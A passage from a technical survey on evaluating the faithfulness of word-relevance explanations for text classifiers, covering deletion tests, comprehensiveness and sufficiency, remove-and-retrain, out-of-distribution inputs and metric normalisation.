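They deleted words in a different order depending on whether the classifier had been right. For correctly classified sentences, where deletion can only lower accuracy, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and expected accuracy to fall. For misclassified sentences, where deletion can only raise accuracy, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, since a negative score for the true class should mark a word that kept the classifier from the correct answer. Deleting the highest-scoring words of a misclassified sentence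 would show little, because it removes support for the true class, which the model already did not predict.

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with squared gradients and with random deletion, which they averaged over ten runs. Deleting words by LRP score changed accuracy the most for both correctly classified and misclassified sentences. On misclassified sentences, deleting by squared gradient changed accuracy less than random deletion did. Words with the lowest squared gradients hardly affect the prediction, so deleting them leaves it wrong, whereas random deletion sometimes removes the word that caused the error.

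Since squared gradients have no signs, this failure was predictable. It is weak evidence for LRP, which had only one competitor.

### More methods on a common scale

In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared more methods on the same model and sentences. They deleted one, two or three words, this time by removing them and joining the remaining words. Setting the deleted words' embeddings to zero instead gave similar results.

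They reported each result on a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion by probability-based occlusion is 100. If $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy, a method's result is

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if random deletion lowered accuracy by 10 points and occlusion lowered it by 50, a method that lowered it by 40 would score 75. A negative score means the method did worse than random deletion.

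| Method | Highest first, correctly classified | Lowest first, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations were below 16 points in the first column and below 5 in the second, so the order of the top four methods in the first column means little, but the gap between them and Gradient × Input is probably real. In a book chapter from the same year, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words and found much the same ranking.

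Probability-based occlusion's 100 is not a perfect score, because the method nearly repeats the test. Occlusion ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the true class's probability. The test then deletes the top-ranked words and checks whether the predicted class changes. For a single deletion, the two procedures are almost identical, and Arras and colleagues accordingly describe occlusion as a brute-force approach. Its score is weak evidence of whether occlusion is faithful in any wider sense, and is useful mainly as a reference point for the other methods. LRP's 97 is more impressive, because LRP never runs the network on a shortened sentence, yet it picks words whose removal has about as much effect.

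A method could in principle exceed 100, because occlusion can miss redundant pairs like "gorgeous" and "charming". Finding the best three words to delete from a 20-word sentence would mean trying all 1,140 combinations.

These results only partly agree with the arithmetic tests. CD and occlusion do well here but failed at subtraction, while Gradient × Input lags here but was nearly perfect at subtraction. One reason may be that deletion depends only on which few words rank highest or lowest, whereas the arithmetic task tests the sizes of the scores. For example, changing a sentence's top three scores from 5, 1 and 0.9 to 1.1, 1 and 0.9 would not affect the deletion result. Among the methods in both comparisons, only the LRP rule that gives gates no relevance came near the top in each.

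### Why results were lower on misclassified sentences

LRP and score-based occlusion fall from nearly 100 on correctly classified sentences to about 50 on misclassified ones. Arras and colleagues attribute occlusion's drop to its use of a class score that does not take the other classes' scores into account.

Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0 and the wrong class has 2.0, so the true class's probability is 0.27. Deleting word A raises the true class's score to 1.3 and leaves the wrong class's score unchanged. Deleting word B lowers the true class's score to 0.9 and the wrong class's to 0.5. Score-based occlusion gives A a relevance of −0.3 and B a relevance of +0.1, so the test deletes A first. The probability rises only to 0.33 and the prediction stays wrong. Deleting B would have raised it to 0.60 and corrected the prediction.

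Word B caused the error by supporting the wrong class, and a relevance score that explains only the true class's output can't show this. LRP, CD and Gradient × Input all have this limitation here, because the experiment uses them to explain only that output. Their lower results therefore don't necessarily mean that they explained it inaccurately.

A simple check is to rank words by their score for the true class minus their score for the predicted class. All of these methods are linear in the weights of the output layer (apart from LRP's small stabiliser), so this subtraction gives each word's relevance to the difference between the two outputs. In the example, A would get −0.3 and B would get 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4, so the test would delete B first. If LRP's result rose towards 100 with these scores, the problem would be the choice of output rather than the propagation rule.

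### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Accuracy is a coarse measure because deleting words can halve the probability of a class without changing the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, introduced two measures based on the probability of the predicted class. Both apply to a rationale $r$, a set of words that supposedly accounts for the prediction. If a method gives scores instead, its highest-scoring words form the rationale.

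$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{comprehensiveness} &= P(\mathbf{x}) - P(\mathbf{x} \setminus r)\\
\text{sufficiency} &= P(\mathbf{x}) - P(r)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $P(\mathbf{x} \setminus r)$ is the probability when the rationale is removed, and $P(r)$ is the probability when only the rationale is kept. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score means the rationale is more sufficient, since the rationale alone comes closer to reproducing the prediction.

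Suppose a classifier gives the review "gorgeous, charming and never dull" a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and two methods each pick one word:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "never" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Never" is the better rationale by comprehensiveness, because removing it turns "never dull" into "dull", but "gorgeous" is better by sufficiency, because it is clearly positive by itself. Neither measure is wrong. A word that works by changing another word tends to have poor sufficiency, and a word with a close substitute in the sentence tends to have poor comprehensiveness.

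Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this is not a measurement error, because "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" does not specify what an explanation claims, which altered inputs bear on that claim or how to combine the results. On this view, someone who wants to know which words the prediction depended on has a reason to use comprehensiveness, and someone who wants a short extract that justifies the prediction has a reason to use sufficiency.

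DeYoung and colleagues avoid fixing the length of the rationale by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the drops in probability. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve. Suppose the probability for a 100-word review starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. The drops are 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55, for a total of 1.55. The formula also includes the starting point, where the drop is zero, so it divides by six and gives 0.26. Some later papers divide by five, which gives 0.31.

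A related measure, the area under the deletion curve, averages the probability that remains as words are deleted one by one until none are left, so lower is better. It gives late deletions much more weight, because half of its steps come after the point where the other measure stops.

DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that passes BERT's output through a bidirectional LSTM with attention. These are its results on long movie reviews, averaged over the five thresholds:

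| Scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scores best on both measures, but gradients and attention rank in a different order on each. The random row is needed to interpret the others. On a fact-checking dataset, attention and random scores both had a sufficiency of 0.122, even though that is nearly as good as attention's 0.097 here.

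We also learn less from the test when the model is poor. On two datasets of very long documents, DeYoung and colleagues used an LSTM without BERT, and it reached F1 scores of only 0.43 and 0.47 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). No method scored above 0.05 for comprehensiveness on either dataset.

These measures are still used, but often with different settings. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models with thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. These thresholds delete 30% of the words on average, compared with about 17% for DeYoung and colleagues' five thresholds, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

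### True or predicted class

For a misclassified sentence, the choice of target class affects not only the scores but also what counts as a successful deletion.

Suppose a classifier labels a very positive review "negative", and deleting "fails" changes the label to "neutral". If the target is the predicted class, the deletion counts as a success because it lowered the probability of "negative". In the accuracy test of Arras and colleagues, it changes nothing, because "neutral" is also wrong. Their classifier mislabels more than half of the test sentences in the five-class task, so the choice between these measures would affect most of the data.

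Using the true class also requires a human label for every sentence. DeYoung and colleagues use the class the model predicts before any deletion, and they keep measuring that class even if a deletion changes the prediction.

### Probabilities, log-odds and changed predictions

The log-odds of a class with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. They can grow without limit, whereas a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), two clues each support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. The same 1.7 drop in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.70 to 0.30. When a test averages probability drops over many sentences, those that the model classified with great confidence therefore contribute little to the average.

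Delaunay audited models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in a single pass. These models are neither recurrent nor sentiment classifiers, but the audit is useful here because it applies several measures to the same word scores. The table shows the smallest model's results on synthetic emergency-room notes, which the model sorted by urgency into three levels. Leave-one-out is occlusion that deletes the word, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on many subsets of the words.

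| Method | Comprehensiveness, probability | Comprehensiveness, log-odds | Sufficiency | Area under deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 2.557 | 0.059 | 0.197 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 2.811 | −0.022 | 0.152 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 2.868 | −0.065 | 0.122 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.446 | 2.811 | −0.053 | 0.130 |
| Random | 0.056 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.561 |

KernelSHAP ranks first on every measure except comprehensiveness measured in probabilities, where LIME ranks first. The differences among the last three methods above the random row are small and come from at most 100 inputs, so they do not justify choosing one over another. All four methods do far better than random scores on every measure, which is a more robust finding.

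The effect of scale was clearer when Delaunay pooled four models. KernelSHAP computed on log-odds beat ordinary KernelSHAP when the test also used log-odds (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the two did not differ detectably when the test used probabilities (p = 0.61). As with occlusion in the LSTM experiment, a method has an advantage when it explains the quantity that the test measures.

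Another option is to count changed predictions. Sun scores a sentence's comprehensiveness as 1 if deleting the top $k$ words changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise, then averages over every $k$. In a two-class model, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.90 to 0.51 scores 0, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 scores 1. Sun's sufficiency is 1 if the top words alone preserve the prediction, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

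*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) tests a sentiment model that outputs both a class and an intensity. Across 728 utterances, deleting the top-ranked positions lowered the class probability by an average of 0.137, compared with 0.024 for random deletion. Keeping only the top-ranked positions raised the probability above its original level on average. DeYoung and colleagues' formula would count this as excellent sufficiency, because the original probability minus the new one is negative. But the predicted intensity moved further from its original value than it did with random positions (0.180 against 0.166), so the top-ranked positions did not reproduce the full prediction. The paper concludes that the retention test does not support sufficiency.

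### A broader comparison with a different ranking

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested explanation methods on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. They masked the words in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area is better, because performance should drop early if the highest-scoring words are the ones the model relies on. The table shows the LSTM results, averaged over five training runs. The datasets are long movie reviews, tweets labelled for sentiment, and e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

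| Method | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient × Input, length | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Gradient × Input, average | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Occlusion | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Shapley sampling | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Gradient length again gives the same word ranking as squared gradients, and averaging Gradient × Input over the embedding dimensions gives the same ranking as the usual sum, because every embedding has the same number of dimensions. These rows are therefore directly comparable with the experiment of Arras and colleagues, in which occlusion did best and squared gradients were well behind Gradient × Input. Here the order is reversed, with squared gradients far ahead of both.

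Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over many dimensions smooths out the differences between words. This could explain why the averaged scores are weak, but not why occlusion is, since occlusion involves no averaging.

The procedures also differ in how much they delete. Three words are 15% of a 20-word sentence, so the test of Arras and colleagues covers only the beginning of Atanasova and colleagues' curve. A method that finds the few most decisive words can do well on the Arras test and still rank the remaining words badly. Occlusion seems especially likely to have this problem, because its scores come from sentences with a single word missing and may be a poor guide to what matters in a sentence that has already lost half its words. In an 800-word movie review, removing any one word will usually barely change the model's output, so most of occlusion's ranking may be noise.

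The sign of a relevance score may also affect the results. Atanasova and colleagues delete the highest-scoring words first from every text, including those the model misclassified. Ranking words by gradient length removes all the influential ones early, whichever class they support, and leaves the model with little evidence. Ranking them by a signed score leaves the words that oppose the target class until last. If the target is the predicted class, deleting the top words of a misclassified text can correct the prediction and raise performance, which this measure would count against the method.

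The comparison did not include LRP or CD, so it doesn't contradict their good results on the sentiment LSTM. But it shows that a method's rank in one deletion test may not carry over to another, even for LSTMs. Running occlusion and squared gradients through both procedures on the same network would show how much of the reversal comes from the procedure rather than the models and texts.

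## What deletion tests can mismeasure

Deleting "fails" from "it never fails to engage us" leaves "it never to engage us", which is out-of-distribution, or unlike the classifier's training data. If the output changes, the classifier may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding erratically to broken text. A deletion test counts both as signs that "fails" was relevant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that damage to the input can account for most of the drop in accuracy. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. Yet a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 64%. The remaining pixels held enough information to classify most images, but the original network had never learned to use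 such images.

Comparing a method with random deletion would fully correct for the damage that deletion does to a sentence only if every deletion did equal damage. Deleting a verb probably disrupts a sentence more than deleting "very", so a method that tends to pick verbs could beat random deletion without finding the evidence the model used.

### Zeroing, dropping, masking and replacing words

An LSTM still takes a step when a word's embedding is set to zero. With $x_t = 0$, the candidate is $\tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$ and the forget gate is $\mathrm{sigm}(W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, so the network can still write to its memory and forgets part of what it held. Dropping the word skips the step but puts words side by side that were apart. For example, dropping "only" from "not only funny" leaves "not funny".

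Arras and colleagues got similar results on the sentiment LSTM whether they zeroed word vectors or dropped the words. They preferred dropping because it gives more natural text, though they acknowledged that it can break the syntax. The similar results make it unlikely that their ranking of methods depends on an odd response to zero vectors, though such a response may be why occlusion failed on subtraction. But both procedures leave the same gap in the sentence, so they would still agree if the gap itself caused part of the change in accuracy.

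This LSTM may be less affected by missing words than most, because its training data included phrases as well as whole sentences. However, these phrases were grammatical units, not sentences with a word missing from the middle.

Transformers offer more ways to remove words. BERT was trained to fill in gaps marked by a special mask token, so the token appeared in its training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. With each method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. Since the missing words were the same, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unlike the training data the altered inputs were.

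Mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed words worked best. On SST-2, zeroing embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did, and dropping words lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. The agreement that Arras and colleagues found between zeroing and dropping words therefore does not necessarily extend to other models.

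Another option is to fill each gap with words sampled from a language model and average the predictions. This produces the most natural sentences, but its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best option, probably because the sampled words add new evidence. If the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible", the classifier can correctly label the new sentence, which is of a familiar kind, as negative and still get the review wrong. For this option, accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

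### Confident predictions on meaningless fragments

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least relevant words instead of the most relevant, a procedure they called input reduction. They scored each word by Gradient × Input for the predicted class, removed the lowest-scoring word, rescored the rest and continued for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To find even shorter inputs, they also searched over which of the five lowest-scoring words to remove.

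They tested three models, all of which contained LSTMs. One answered questions about a paragraph, one answered questions about an image, and one judged whether a sentence followed from another (entailment), contradicted it or did neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. Then they gave people 200 examples per task that the model had got right:

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
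|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (F1) | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| Sentence pairs, entailment | 1.5 | 76% | 28% |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 1.5 | 55% | 53% |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 1.5 | 76% | 61% |

The models gave the same answers to the reduced inputs as to the originals, usually with similar confidence. Deleting every word except "did" from the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" raised the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. When people chose between a reduced input and a randomly shortened one, they split almost evenly on most tasks.

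By DeYoung and colleagues' formula, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 scored by a rationale that preserves the model's confidence exactly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training lowers a model's confidence on meaningless inputs. They found the same behaviour in earlier checkpoints of the paragraph model, so overfitting late in training can't fully explain it.

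But a fragment that means nothing to people may still describe what the model used. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentence pairs to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81% of the time. This suggests that many of the fragments contain regularities of the dataset that both models had learned. Feng and colleagues also note that a model can learn this task to some extent from the second sentence alone. If a model predicts "contradiction" from the word "dancing", a heat map that highlights only "dancing" could be faithful even though it would look absurd.

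Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where short fragments are less strange because a word like "gorgeous" is informative by itself. Abrupt shifts in relevance are a more serious problem for deletion tests on reviews. In one question, removing a single word that hardly mattered changed "advertisement" from the most relevant word to the least relevant. A ranking based on the full sentence may therefore stop applying after a few deletions.

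### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Score the inputs of every training and test example with the original network.
2. Replace a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring inputs in each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and compare this with the result of removing random inputs.

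The retrained network has seen the same kind of gaps in training, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method all did worse than random removal on images, although they had appeared to work when the network was not retrained.

Hooker and colleagues also illustrated the need for retraining with artificial data. Each example had 16 inputs, only four of which depended on the quantity $z$ that determined the class:

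$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Here $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random noise, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for the other 12 inputs. They removed these 12 first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only the test with retraining showed that the ranking was bad.

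The formula allows another reading, because the noise $\eta$ affects all 16 inputs and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" ones to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model probably depended on those 12, and the test without retraining detected that. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four remaining inputs, which makes the 12 look irrelevant. ROAR measures whether the removed inputs were needed to solve the task, not whether a particular model used them.

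The image results suggest the same thing. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, did as well as the three common methods or better. It could explain the network faithfully only by luck, but it can find pixels that hold information about the class.

### Retraining recurrent sentiment classifiers

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text, starting from a problem with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked". If the test masks "great" and retrains the model, the model can use "liked" instead and perform just as well, even though the high score for "great" was correct.

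Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the words, retrains, computes new scores with the retrained model and masks another 10%. If "liked" has become important to the retrained model, a faithful method should now give it a high score. They summarise the result as the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the method, divided by the largest possible area. A value of 100% would mean performance dropped at once to its level with every word masked, and a negative value means the method did worse than random masking.

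The table shows results for a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and for RoBERTa, averaged over five training runs. SNLI is the dataset of sentence pairs that Feng and colleagues used.

| Method | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SNLI | RoBERTa, SST | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Gradient length | 7.6 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 28.0 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
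| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 32.9 | 35.1 |

For the LSTM on sentiment, Gradient × Input does much better than gradient length, as it did when Arras and colleagues deleted words. Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite for their LSTM. The two methods that do best on SST do worse than random on SNLI. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they cannot recommend any method in general. They did not test LRP, CD or occlusion.

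They accept that the test concerns an architecture and a dataset, not one trained model. This matters to a user who wants to know why a released classifier misclassified "it never fails to engage us", since a retrained copy may have learned to use "never" differently. Recursion doesn't solve this. If the second round identifies "liked", that shows the method can explain the second model, but it isn't evidence about the first model's use of "great".

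Retraining can also give the model new cues to the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing inputs. In text, the unmasked words can also reveal the label. If the scores explain the true class, the test masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, so the new model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. For image heat maps, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias in ROAR, related to how blurry the maps are.

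### Training a model to expect missing words

Hase and colleagues reject part of the argument for retraining. They argue that when removing a word from a trained model's input changes the output, the removal unambiguously caused the change. A model to which the shortened sentence was familiar would be a different model, so how it would have responded is a separate question.

Their own objection is that out-of-distribution inputs make the scores partly arbitrary. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then computes occlusion scores with the mask token. Every score compares the output for a word with the output for the mask alone. The training data contained no masks, so the random starting weights and other technical settings largely determine the output for the mask. People expect relevance scores to reflect what the model learned from data, but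 these scores partly reflect those weights and settings.

They recommend adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words.

Feng and colleagues had earlier trained models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs. With this training, the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and human performance on these questions rose from 32% to 52%. Hase and colleagues' training should also discourage confidence in fragments like "did", though it looks like the reverse approach. A model that sees the same uninformative fragment with many different labels does best by being uncertain about it.

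*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses similar training to run a recursive test without retraining. The test masks some of the top words, recomputes the scores with the same model and checks at each step that the masked input is still in-distribution. Unlike ROAR, this evaluates the model people will use. But developers have to plan for the test before training, and it doesn't work for an LSTM already trained on complete sentences.

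### Faithfulness relative to a set of interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiarity with the altered inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a set of interventions, such as masking a word, and a tolerance $\xi$. An explanation has to meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, with an error of at most $\xi$.
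- **Validity:** the model's training covered interventions of this kind.

Suppose masking either "gorgeous" or "charming" alone lowers the class score by 0.2, but masking both lowers it by 2.0. Occlusion gives each word a score of 0.2, which exactly matches the effect of masking that word. Adding the two scores predicts a drop of 0.4 for masking both, which is off by 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.5, the scores are faithful for masking one word but not for masking both.

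Under this definition, occlusion scores for the sentiment LSTM lack validity, however well they do in a deletion test, because the network was not trained on inputs with missing words. Steerling-8B, the language model that the 2026 paper introduces, was trained to restore masked words, so its training did include masked inputs.

The definition partly provides the scale Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, because one can report the error and the interventions it applies to. It does this by measuring how the output responds to certain changes instead of how the model reached its output. Two models that respond identically to every masking would therefore get the same result, even if they worked differently inside.

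### Comparing deletion scores between models

Training a model to expect missing words also changes what its deletion scores mean. Hase and colleagues found that comprehensiveness was often much lower for models trained this way, but the lower scores don't necessarily mean that their explanations were worse.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why this doesn't follow. It considers simple models with four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. Deleting an input sets it to zero, and the score is the average drop in output over the four deletions. The table shows the lowest and highest scores possible under any deletion order.

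| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so the correct relevance scores are the weights. Even so, a perfect explanation gets 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. These values differ because the second model relies mainly on one input. The highest possible value for the "or" model is low because its inputs are redundant.

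Real models differ as much. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score $A$ by the limits for that model and input:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, and a 12-word review has 479 million of them. For longer texts, beam search approximates the limits by extending only the most promising partial orders. Rescaling can't change which of two methods scores higher on a single sentence, but it can change which scores higher over a whole dataset, because it gives more weight to sentences with a narrow range between their limits.

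Hase and colleagues' results show how much the highest achievable score matters when interpreting a method's raw score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 for ordinary models to 36.3 for models with the extra training. The best score from any method they compared also fell, from 72.8 to 47.8, so LIME rose from 71% of the best known score to 76%. Its explanations may have improved slightly even though its raw score dropped by about 16 points.

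Rescaling does nothing about unfamiliar inputs, since the limits themselves come from running the model on masked text.

### Controlling how much text remains

Some newer tests treat relevance scores as probabilities instead of a ranking. With scores between 0 and 1, a word that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the input; otherwise, the test sets its embedding to zero. A companion test gives the same word an 80% chance of being removed. Both tests measure how much the model's output distribution changes.

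In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method could do well in the first of these tests just by giving high scores to everything. On IMDB reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 for keeping relevant words, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, and beat all six established methods in that comparison.

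Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. To reach a target average of 0.6, $\alpha$ must be 0.5, which turns the scores into 0.9 and 0.3. With this adjustment, all methods keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

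With this correction, random scores came last on SST-2 in the test that keeps relevant words, on both Llama and Mistral. But in the test that removes relevant words, they came second of nine methods on one model and first on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context than a low $\pi$ leaves them or whether the methods rank the top words badly.

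Damage to the text may also contribute. The removal test counts any change in the output distribution, whatever its direction, so it can't show whether the model has lost evidence or is reacting to a strange input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike natural text. Fixing the amount of text doesn't solve this problem, though it does make the comparison between methods fairer.

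### Winning a test by optimising it

Any deletion score can serve as a target for a search. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search to find the word order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They compared it with standard methods on SST, using a RoBERTa classifier:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
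|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search scores best because it tries many deletions and keeps those that do best on the test. Occlusion has an advantage in deletion tests for the same reason, and no method can beat it when a test deletes only the top word and counts changed two-class predictions. Zhou and Shah add that, for any explanation method, someone can define a test on which it scores best.

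They then ask why anyone who accepts a test as a measure of quality would use a method that doesn't optimise it. One answer is that the search may exploit weaknesses in the test. Feng and colleagues' input reduction resembles a search for good sufficiency scores, and it returned only the word "did". Hase and colleagues found that even choosing the best of many random word sets beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. They recommend optimising these scores only for models trained on inputs with missing words, which are less likely to give extreme outputs on odd fragments.

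Zhou and Shah looked for such exploitation and found no strong evidence of it. Their search also did well on average on deletion measures it had not optimised, and it was competitive on tests with known answers. These results are better evidence for the method than its win on the measure it optimised, because it could have done badly on these other tests.

A fairer test of LRP on the sentiment LSTM would first fine-tune the network on reviews with random words missing. A beam search could then estimate the best possible deletion score for each sentence, and the gap between that score and LRP's would indicate how much LRP had missed. The result would apply to the fine-tuned copy. Extending it to the original network would require evidence that the two networks use words in the same way.

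## Negation and intensification as tests of relevance scores

Researchers can use negators and intensifiers to test relevance scores on inputs that resemble the training data. Putting "not" before "good" changes the sentiment and leaves ordinary English, whereas deleting a word often leaves broken text. But relevance scores are supposed to describe the network, so researchers first have to find out how the network handles "not", which may differ from how people understand it. Even then, it isn't obvious what score "not" should get.

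### How negators and intensifiers change people's ratings

One simple theory is that a negator reverses the sign of the sentiment, turning +0.5 into −0.5. Another is that it shifts the sentiment by a fixed amount towards the opposite pole. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, tested both theories on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has separate human ratings for a phrase such as "very good" and for its negated form. They fitted their models on 1,845 of the 2,261 such pairs they found, then predicted people's ratings of the other 416 negated phrases on a scale from 0 to 1.

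| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reversal | 0.148 |
| Fixed shift | 0.145 |
| Separate shifts for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases | 0.139 |
| Recursive neural network | 0.110 |

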